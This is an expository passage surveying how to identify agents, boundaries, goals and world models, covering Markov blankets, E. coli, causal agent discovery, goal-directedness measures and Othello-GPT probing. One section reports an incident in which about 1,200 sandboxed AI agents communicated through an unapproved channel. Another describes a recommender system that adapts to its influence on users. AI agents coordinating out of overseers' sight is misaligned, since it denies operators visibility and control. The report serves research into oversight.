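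The equation works better for histories than for single moments. If someone knows only the membrane's current state, the food stored inside the cell is still evidence of how rich the water has been lately, and so of how rich it is now. If they know the membrane's whole history, including everything that has crossed it, the stores add no information about the water. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, stress that systems with a blanket in this historical sense usually don't have one in the long-run statistics of their momentary states.

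Blankets are central to the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things as minimising a measure of surprise. Some of its supporters have used them to argue about where organisms, and even minds, end. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object that these arguments confuse two kinds of blanket. The first, which they call a "Pearl blanket", is a tool for calculation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It shows what one can ignore when working out the value of a variable in a given model. The second, a "Friston blanket", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a physical boundary between a thing and the rest of the world. There is plenty of evidence that Pearl blankets are useful in statistics, but the existence of Friston blankets needs a separate argument.

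E. coli shows why. In a model that contains only food, receptors and the cell's chemistry, the membrane separates the inside from the outside. If someone adds ultraviolet light to the model, which passes through the membrane and damages the DNA, the state of the receptors no longer accounts for all the statistical dependence between inside and outside. The cell is the same, but the list of variables is longer. To call the membrane *the* boundary, one has to argue that the shorter list is the right one, and that argument can't come from the equation. The published version, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), likewise concludes that drawing real boundaries takes extra philosophical premises, however successful the mathematics is.

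*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022), one of 35 published commentaries, argues in reply that the distinction between blankets as useful devices and blankets as real boundaries is too sharp, and that there is a continuum between them. That seems right for E. coli, whose membrane keeps most molecules out regardless of what anyone's model includes. But it would be more useful to know how to place an unfamiliar boundary on the continuum, particularly in a system with no membrane.

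### Boundaries that move

Even if blankets are real, there are far too many of them. Beck and Ramstead note that every microscopic element has one at every moment. Some earlier researchers narrowed the choice by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements over time. This rules out an arbitrary drop in the middle of a pond, because water flows through it. But it also rules out flames and living cells, which exchange matter with their surroundings, and it still counts any stretch of an unburnt fuse as an object.

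Beck and Ramstead's program allows the boundary to move. It labels each element as inside, boundary or environment, and these labels can change, but an element can go from inside to environment only through the boundary. Among the possible labellings, the program looks for one that gives a simple description of how the whole system behaves. The definition of a blanket doesn't require simplicity, so the program already relies on a small theory of abstraction, in the form of a separate rule about which summaries are good.

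One test uses Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks another out at the far end. A method that requires a fixed blanket found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new program usually found one of two answers. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object and the balls at rest are the environment. In the other, the balls at rest are a boundary between the moving balls on the left and those on the right. People also see the cradle in both ways, so the program captures something about human perception, but even with five balls it doesn't consistently find the same objects.

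In another test, a simulation of particles that attract and repel one another produces something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The program could use up to eleven objects and used five: the disorder at the start, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably call the two membranes one membrane at different ages. None of the five objects is the whole cell, partly because the researchers had set the program up to look for parts.

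Beck and Ramstead say that good labels help with prediction and data compression, but claim no metaphysical significance for them. They define an object's type entirely by how its boundary behaves, so finding a cell's boundary doesn't show what is going on inside it. Two cells whose boundaries behaved identically would be of the same type, even if one contained a world model and the other an enormous lookup table.

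### Treating the cell as a reasoner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what a system will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what is known about the system's parts. The *intentional stance* treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, and the intentional stance for a chess computer. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* applies this distinction to E. coli. An individual bacterium probably does no deep causal reasoning, but treating it as if it had goals is still useful because selection has adapted it to the conditions its ancestors met.

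*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the two stances into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by a goal, assuming that the agent usually takes the best action for reaching it. An observer then compares how well the two kinds of description predict the system's behaviour. Suppose the agent descriptions together give the observed behaviour a probability of 1 in 100, and the device descriptions together give it 1 in 1,000. An observer who initially considered agent and device equally likely should now assign a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, to the system being an agent.

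A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. E. coli is probably another, since "tumble less when food is increasing" is hardly longer than "get to the food". Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the observer's prior beliefs and computing power. If computing time doesn't count against a description, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a program of fixed length that works out its best actions, so an agent description can never be much shorter than a device description. Orseau and colleagues also assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, which is a large part of the problem for a bacterium.

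Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), assumes that bacteria are agents and tries to make the definition of an agent precise. But its working definition allows any agent to have any goals, so it doesn't help identify a bacterium's goals.

### Looking for a model in the equations

Wentworth hoped to find a world model in the cell's chemistry, so that the answer would depend less on the observer. He looked for a *naive Bayes* model, one of the simplest ways to infer a hidden fact from several clues. It assumes that the clues are independent once the fact is known, like the rolls of a die whose bias is known. Each clue then raises or lowers a running score by a fixed amount. The test is whether what a system computes could be rewritten as such a score.

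Some systems fail, such as a hypothetical cell with two on/off sensors that responds only when exactly one is on. Since either sensor alone has the same effect, each must add the same amount to the score. But both together have the same effect as neither, so that amount must be zero. In the only naive Bayes model that fits, the sensors provide no evidence about anything.

Now suppose that the cell's response depends on how many sensors are on. Many models fit, including these three, each of which starts by giving the hidden fact a 50% chance:

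| Hidden fact | How often each sensor is right | Belief with none on | Belief with one on | Belief with both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food is near | 75% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Food is near | 90% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Poison is near | 75% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Nothing in how the cell works is a reason to prefer one row over another. The mathematics requires only that some hidden fact exists, and doesn't specify what that fact is called or how strong the evidence is.

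Wentworth had similar trouble when he tried the test on a published set of equations for E. coli's food-seeking. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he reports that the calculation was extremely unstable numerically and that the match between the chemistry and the model was "very underspecified". His account is brief and gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much of the trouble came from these particular equations. He concludes that the usual definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing.

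*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), by Nathaniel Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor, defines when an interpretation of this kind is consistent. The interpretation assigns a belief, which is a set of probabilities, to each internal state of a physical system. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, the new belief is the one Bayes' rule would give after updating the old belief on that input.

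A machine that counts heads and tails can be interpreted as learning the bias of a coin, and this interpretation is consistent for many different initial beliefs. Even a stone can be consistently interpreted as always being certain of the same thing. Consistency therefore rules out some interpretations, but it doesn't pick out one as correct.

### Two goals for the same behaviour

Suppose everyone agreed on the cell's boundary and on its world model, which represents only whether food is increasing. Its goal would still be uncertain. A simplified version of its choice looks like this, with the numbers showing how much more or less food each action leads to:

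| Action | When food is increasing | When food is decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | +1 | −1 |
| Tumble | 0 | 0 |

Consider two explanations of what the cell does:

- **It wants more food and always picks the best action for its goal.** It runs when food is increasing and tumbles when food is decreasing.
- **It wants less food and always picks the worst action for its goal.** When food is increasing, running is the worst action, because it leads to more food. When food is decreasing, tumbling is the worst, because it forgoes a chance to have less. So the cell again runs in the first case and tumbles in the second.

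No amount of watching the cell could tell these two explanations apart, but someone who wanted to help it would add sugar to the water if they accepted the first and remove sugar if they accepted the second.

The second explanation seems perverse, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). The second explanation is the first with two signs reversed, so it is barely longer. They proved that any behaviour has perverse explanations like this that are at most a small fixed amount longer than the simplest possible one. When a creature makes mistakes, the explanation that people consider correct may be considerably longer, since it has to describe the mistakes as well as the goal.

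People get round this by assuming how competent the creature is. Biologists have to do the same, and it is hard to get right. Earlier researchers had argued that bacteria sense chemicals about as well as physics allows, but E. coli turned out to fall short by a factor of about 100. It may be trying to climb gradients quickly with equipment that is noisy or uses a lot of energy. Or, as Mattingly and colleagues suggest, selection may also have favoured other abilities, such as staying where the food is most concentrated, in which case E. coli could be quite good at a mixture of tasks despite climbing poorly.

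They propose to measure individual cells and mutants. If some come closer to the physical limit, an unavoidable defect in the machinery can't explain why the typical cell does so badly, which would point to resource demands or competing tasks. The experiment is sensible and doesn't need a theory of abstraction. But it assumes that selection made the cell good at something, which excludes the perverse explanation.

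### What counts as a copy

If we infer the cell's goals from what natural selection favors, its most basic goal might be to reproduce. This again raises Wentworth's question of what makes one thing a copy of another.

E. coli reproduces by dividing in two, and the two daughters contain different atoms in different arrangements. If a copy had to match atom for atom, no bacterium would ever have reproduced. But if it only had to be the same general kind of thing, a candle flame would reproduce when it lit another candle. Matching DNA seems a better criterion, but it would exclude a daughter with a single mutation, and evolution depends on mutations. It would also count a test tube full of copied DNA as a colony of bacteria.

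Beck and Ramstead's definition of a type suggests another criterion, that a copy is an object whose boundary behaves the same way. But even genetically identical cells behave differently. In the 2021 experiments, some cells spent 74% of their time running and others 93%, so somebody would have to decide how much variation to allow. The definition also depends on the environment, so moving a cell from rich water to poor water might make it a different type.

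In work on *tiling agents*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, have studied the related question of how a program could prove that a successor it builds will keep certain properties. Wentworth objects that nobody who wanted to understand evolution would start with proofs. He would first define exact copying in a physical world, then allow small errors and check the model against how real organisms evolve.

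### What a theory of abstraction could settle

A theory of abstraction would probably help most with the copying problem. A natural latent has to be readable from each part of a system alone, so a theory based on natural latents might treat a cell and its descendants as the parts and look for information that can be learned from any one of them. That information would include most of the genome and the general layout of the cell, but not the positions of the atoms. The theory would still need a principled way to set the tolerance for errors.

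Wentworth also suggests two constraints that might make agents easier to identify. One is that only some structures in the world are natural things, and agents should be among them. This would reduce the number of candidate boundaries, much as Beck and Ramstead's preference for simplicity does. The other is that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to something in its environment. In the two-sensor example, this would rule out the interpretation involving poison if the sensors respond to food.

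The second constraint is harder to apply to the real cell. In the 2021 experiments, the cells swam towards methyl-aspartate, a chemical that resembles a nutrient but is useless to E. coli as food. One could say that they mistook it for food, or that their world model never represented food, only whatever binds to the receptors. If the constraint requires a perfect correspondence between the model and the world, it rules out mistaken models. If it allows mistakes, the theory needs a way to tell whether a mismatch is a mistake or a sign that the model is about something else.

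A theory that correctly identified the cell's boundary and the relevant variable would still leave open whether the cell seeks food competently or avoids it incompetently, because both explanations use the same boundary and variable. Evolution gives a good reason to prefer the first explanation, since cells that swam away from food would have left few descendants. But that reason depends on the history of the cell's ancestors, which even the best possible summary of the cell as it is now wouldn't contain.

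## Finding the agent in a causal diagram of a mouse and its cheese

Many explanations can fit what we see a creature do, so it makes sense to interfere as well as watch. Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It works as well as a plumber's plug, but if someone widens the pipe, water gets past the rock, whereas a plumber would fit a bigger plug. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world in a different way.

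They also describe a procedure for finding agents by experiment, and their simplest example is a mouse.

### The mouse on the ice

The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$, and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

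In a causal graph, each arrow between variables stands for a direct influence. Here the graph is $D \to X \to U$. An experimenter finds the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable by hand and overriding its usual causes. Interventions can distinguish causes from correlations. A falling barometer often comes before rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain.

Kenton and colleagues then add a mechanism variable for each ordinary one, to represent the rule that produces it. The mechanism of the mouse's position, $\tilde X$, is the slipperiness of the ice, $p$; that of its utility, $\tilde U$, is the placing of the cheese, $q$; and that of its choice, $\tilde D$, is its policy. If the mouse plays the game many times, an intervention on an ordinary variable affects a single round, after the mouse has settled on its policy. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every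 round, so the mouse can learn about it and adapt.

The procedure goes like this:

1. **Find the ordinary arrows.** The experimenter holds all the variables but two fixed, varies one of the two and watches the other. Changing the mouse's choice changes its position, and changing its position changes its chance of getting cheese. If its position is fixed, its choice makes no difference to the cheese, so there is no arrow from $D$ to $U$.
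2. **Find the arrows between mechanisms.** At first, going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, these figures swap and the mouse learns to go left. This gives an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Restoring $q$ and changing $p$ to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, also makes it switch. This gives an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.
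3. **Find what the mouse cares about for its own sake.** The experimenter now gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it stands. It stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the diagram to cut off, so the arrow from $\tilde U$ survives this test. It must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, and it does, because a mouse that slides about at random has no reason to change its policy. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests terminal.
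4. **Read off the agent.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility, and its position is neither.

The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ runs opposite to the ordinary arrows, because the mouse's policy depends on what its choices will lead to. The rock's size has no such arrow.

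But the procedure doesn't show whether the mouse likes cheese. A mouse that hated cheese would also switch sides when the cheese moved, so the procedure would produce the same arrows. This kind of experiment also wouldn't distinguish between the two opposite explanations of *E. coli*'s behaviour.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

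- Agents always respond in the best possible way to changes in the mechanisms, which means that they have to know about them.
- If several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that change for the sake of later effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.
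- Each agent's decisions affect its own utility, and different agents don't share a utility.

The procedure depends heavily on the third assumption, which nearly amounts to assuming that only agents behave like agents. The first assumption excludes a mouse that learns slowly or badly. In practice, the procedure can still detect an agent that responds imperfectly, but it may also find agents that aren't there.

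Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in the environment, but the trained policy is usually fixed. The same is probably true of *E. coli*, with natural selection in place of the designers.

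The mechanism variables can reveal influences that an ordinary diagram hides. Tom Everitt and others had earlier analysed a system that recommends content and might push people towards extreme views, because the clicks of people with such views are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react to the content differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The supposedly safe system may therefore be adapting to how it influences people.

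### Drawing the mouse differently

Everything so far depends on the three variables in the diagram. If the modeller leaves one out, the procedure assigns its role to a neighbour:

| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility | What the agent seems to be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese | The mouse is trying to get the cheese |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese | The mouse and the floor together are trying to get the cheese |
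| Choice, position | Choice | Position | The mouse is trying to reach the right-hand square |

In the second row, the mouse merges with its floor. Moving the cheese from right to left lowers the chance that the mouse ends up on the right from 75% to 25%, so the mouse's position now appears to adapt. In the third row, the mouse seems to want the right-hand square for its own sake, and anyone who moved the cheese would see the mouse change its mind for no apparent reason. Kenton and colleagues get the same three patterns from a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings.

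Adding variables to the diagram can split the mouse into two agents. Some AI systems have a *critic*, which estimates the reward from each action, and an *actor*, which picks the action with the highest estimate. If a mouse were built this way, its critic would estimate a 0.70 chance of cheese on the right and 0.30 on the left, so its actor would go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese but keeps the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right. The critic adapts to the cheese, but only to make its estimates more accurate. The procedure therefore identifies the critic and the actor as separate agents, and getting cheese isn't the utility of either.

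A coarser diagram of an actor and critic shows a single agent, with an incentive to influence the state of the world and its reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate but reject a third, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as machinery, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

They concede that what counts as a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent" and that their procedure doesn't choose the variables, but they offer some advice on choosing them. A variable should represent something the modeller is concerned with, and it should be clear how to measure and change it. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. They add that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents.

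This advice is good for the mouse but much less useful for a neural network. Researchers can measure and change every activation in a network, and the activations easily meet the other formal requirements. The only remaining guide is the modeller's sense of what matters, which a theory of abstraction is supposed to replace.

### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables is also arbitrary. The same causal facts can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent only in a diagram that includes them. MacDermott and colleagues instead use an ordinary causal graph and quantify the intentional stance by measuring how well a goal predicts what a system does.

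Their mouse can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and the two are equally likely. For a single decision like this, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log_2 \pi'(D \mid S) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, $S$ is the side the cheese is on, and $n$ is the number of possible actions. The alternatives $\pi'$ are policies that pursue the goal $U$ with some level of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the level of competence that best predicts the mouse's actions, and measures how much better that prediction is than a blind guess.

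Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it wants cheese and succeeds 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each move. A blind guess leaves 1 bit, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 and 1 into 0.19 and 0.69.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, so this measure doesn't distinguish liking cheese from hating it either.

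The score depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. If a mouse on Kenton and colleagues' ice always chooses the right direction, its choices score 1 bit. But the movement that the mouse and floor produce together is towards the cheese only 75% of the time, so it scores about a fifth of a bit.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would mean little. A system may also score low because nobody thought to measure what it is after. They therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence. In one of their tests, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region on a small grid. As they enlarged the region, the optimal policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies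 would have done well by accident.

### Goal-directedness in language models

With language models, poor results might mean that a model isn't pursuing its goal or that it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

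In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Picking two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower on average. If a model's skill at measuring single blocks implies it could build an 18 cm tower, but it builds a 17 cm one, its score is $2/3$.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouragement in the prompt helped only a little. The models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method. The method works only when researchers can divide a task into parts and test each one, and it assumes that the model is the agent and that the instructions state its goal.

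That second assumption can fail. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests the goal was guiding it. Then they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Without the key in the grid, nobody would have seen this attraction, and someone who included the key as a variable might conclude that the model had a second, weaker goal.

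Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. This helps to distinguish a model that is aiming for the wrong place from one whose map misplaces the goal. But the researchers still had to decide in advance to look for the positions of the model and the goal.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

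In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize Kenton and colleagues' concession. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to reach them. Abel and colleagues argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame.

They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person feeling their way with a stick can count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the world. They cite Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables for the source of actions. For goals, they consider a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, and one could say that doing so is its goal. Whether something adapts depends on what counts as a change. A policy that always gives the same response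 to the same input adapts in the sense that its response depends on the input, although the rule linking inputs to responses never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", but a defender of objective boundaries can object that the possible frames need not be equally good. In physics, velocity depends on the frame of reference, but exact rules convert one observer's measurements into another's. There may be similar rules for the redrawn mice in the table, since leaving out a decision transfers its role to the thing it affects, and all three diagrams contain exactly one agent. But the number of agents can change too, as it does with the actor and critic, and nobody has worked out general conversion rules. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof of their thesis, to future work.

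The defender can also point out that some boundaries still work when the surroundings change. If someone carries the mouse to a dry floor, it still goes to the cheese, so a description of the mouse alone still works, but a description of the mouse and the ice together is useless. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, without endorsing it. If a principle like this always led to the same boundary, agency would still be relative to a frame, but the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary.

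*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) puts the defence another way, by dividing the problem in two. *Agenthood* requires a layer of organisation stable enough to have an inside, an outside and a set of possible actions. *Agency* then requires that different actions lead to different futures, measurable by how much information the actions could transmit to the outside world. A mouse on a dry floor has one bit of control over whether it ends up on the left or the right. On ice so slippery that it slides either way at random, it has none. Requiring stability rules out many contrived boundaries, but a mouse, one of its cells and a colony of mice are all fairly stable.

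### The model, the instance or the group

The same choice arises with AI systems in use today. A company can run many copies of one trained model. Each copy, or *instance*, has its own task and its own record of what it has read and done, and instances may exchange messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) communicated through an unapproved channel, and agents coordinated projects that lasted several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August report on the incident by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

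Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't single out one agent in a case like this. If a model's weights are fixed, only the training process can adapt them. But an instance can adapt by reading. If it reads that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it will probably stop using that command. If its warning leads the other instances to stop too, the group is also adapting.

When several decision-makers share a utility, the procedure merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues found that it merged a human and a robot assistant who wanted the same thing, which they regard as an error to fix. Merging a thousand copies of one model that are working towards the same result is less obviously an error.

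One could test the group by giving new information to one instance and watching the others, which requires no theory of abstraction. But the experiment works only if somebody suspects that the instances are connected, and a diagram based on the system's official design would have omitted the unapproved channel and shown 1,200 separate agents.

### Components or subagents

Researchers disagree about what they should expect to find inside an agent. One proposal divides agency into four components that can exist separately: goals, the ability to act, knowledge of the situation, and the ability to plan. A company's board of directors plans on behalf of the company, and a navigation app plans routes without having goals of its own. Engineers could build an AI system from such components, none of which has to be an agent.

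A rival proposal treats an agent as a collection of smaller agents, which may themselves consist of smaller ones. Its supporters want to develop a mathematical theory of how these subagents interact, then search a network's weights and activations for the patterns the theory predicts. For illustration, the largest subagents might account for 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and the next level down for 80% of the remainder, for a total of 96%. One critic is fairly pessimistic about finding such a theory and expects today's networks to be too messy to have such neat parts.

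The actor and critic can be described either as two components of one reward-seeking system or as two subagents, each with a goal other than the reward.

The choice matters for Wentworth's hope of showing that a trained network contains no agents. If agency has separable components, a network that can plan but has no goals would pass an inspection for agents, yet it would become part of one as soon as someone gave it a written goal. If agents consist of subagents, inspectors would have to search at every scale, including scales at which nobody has yet defined variables. A theory of abstraction could supply those variables, which Kenton and colleagues' procedure could then test. But the theory might also show that the model, the instance and the group are all natural units. Which one to treat as the agent would then depend on whether the aim was to retrain it, switch it off or cut its lines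 of communication.

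## Whether a network that plays Othello contains a model of the board

Nobody has chosen the variables inside a neural network in advance, as somebody had for the mouse's diagram, so it is hard even to begin answering Wentworth's question about what kinds of thing show up in world models. Researchers have therefore practised on networks whose "world" is small enough to know completely. The best-known case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It might have built a world model, meaning an internal record of which discs are where, or only learned many statistical regularities about which moves tend to follow which.

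In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. The list of moves determines the state of the board, but working out that state takes some effort because a disc may change colour many times.

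### A network that saw only moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, on 20 million randomly generated legal games. They gave it each game as a sequence of labels for squares, without the rules or the information that the squares form a grid. It had to predict legal moves, not good ones. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, chose illegal moves 5% of the time.

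Memorising whole games can't explain this. When the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

To look for the board, they used *probes*, which are small programs that learn to predict something from a network's activations, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe can only compare weighted sums of the activations. It got at least 20% of the squares wrong on the trained network, little better than the roughly 27% it got wrong on an untrained one. A nonlinear probe, a two-layer neural network, got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but still about 25% on the untrained one.

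An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, let the calculation continue, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68 when its predictions were judged against the altered board.

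They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are the better test because the network can't have learned regularities about positions that never occur.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe could recover the board if each disc was labeled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. This change raised the linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

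The new labels suit the network's task because it has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when discs are labelled as belonging to the player moving or to the opponent. With black and white labels, the network would need two versions of the rule. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes the same argument and also finds that the new labels work better.

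The old labels failed because a disc's colour depends on two facts in combination. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is playing, or if it is "theirs" and white is playing. Neither fact alone reveals the colour, so no weighted sum of the two can. The naive Bayes model failed for the same reason on the hypothetical bacterium that responds when exactly one of its two sensors is on. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts, so Li and colleagues' probe probably computed the colours itself.

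The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The network then made 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they removed a disc instead, the network made 0.02 mistakes per position.

The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but they suggest different conclusions about the network. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could say that the network represents distance nonlinearly, or that it linearly represents squared distance, which is the natural variable because it appears in Newton's law. They suspect that what counts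 as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder".

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that "mine" and "theirs" suit the game better than "black" and "white", because the rules are the same for both players. That seems right, but the theory of natural latents can't rank one set of labels above the other, because both count as the same latent.

The network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a shortcut for late positions, when most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move.

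These experiments are several years old and concern one tiny network, but later work supports the main result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It reports that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned strongly similar board features. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement, but the test is fairly mild because all seven models have related designs and learned from the same sort of data.

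### Matching a network to an algorithm

The interventions on Othello-GPT follow a pattern that researchers have since made precise under the name *causal abstraction*. It needs a low-level model, such as a neural network, a high-level model, such as a short algorithm, and a map $\tau$ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Each intervention $i$ on the network must also correspond to an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

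$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for all the interventions in question, where $N_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$ and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the corresponding one. In other words, intervening and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then intervening.

For example, suppose a tiny network adds up a bill for two items and delivery. Its first neuron computes the sum of the two prices minus the delivery charge, its second computes twice the delivery charge, and its output is the sum of the two neurons. The proposed algorithm adds the prices to get a subtotal and then adds delivery. The map takes the delivery charge to be half the second neuron, and the subtotal to be the first neuron plus half the second.

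With prices of 2 and 3 and a delivery charge of 4, the neurons have the values 1 and 8, and the output is 9. Now change the subtotal from 5 to 7:

- **Intervene, then map.** To make the subtotal 7 without changing delivery, set the first neuron to 3. The output becomes 3 + 8 = 11. The map translates this state as a subtotal of 7, delivery of 4 and a total of 11.
- **Map, then intervene.** The map translates the original state as a subtotal of 5 and delivery of 4. Set the subtotal to 7, and the algorithm gives a total of 11.

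The results agree. A cruder map that equates the first neuron with the subtotal would fail, because setting that neuron to 7 makes the network output 15, while the algorithm predicts 11.

Researchers take the new value from another input, such as a bill whose items come to 7, and insert it into the original calculation. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

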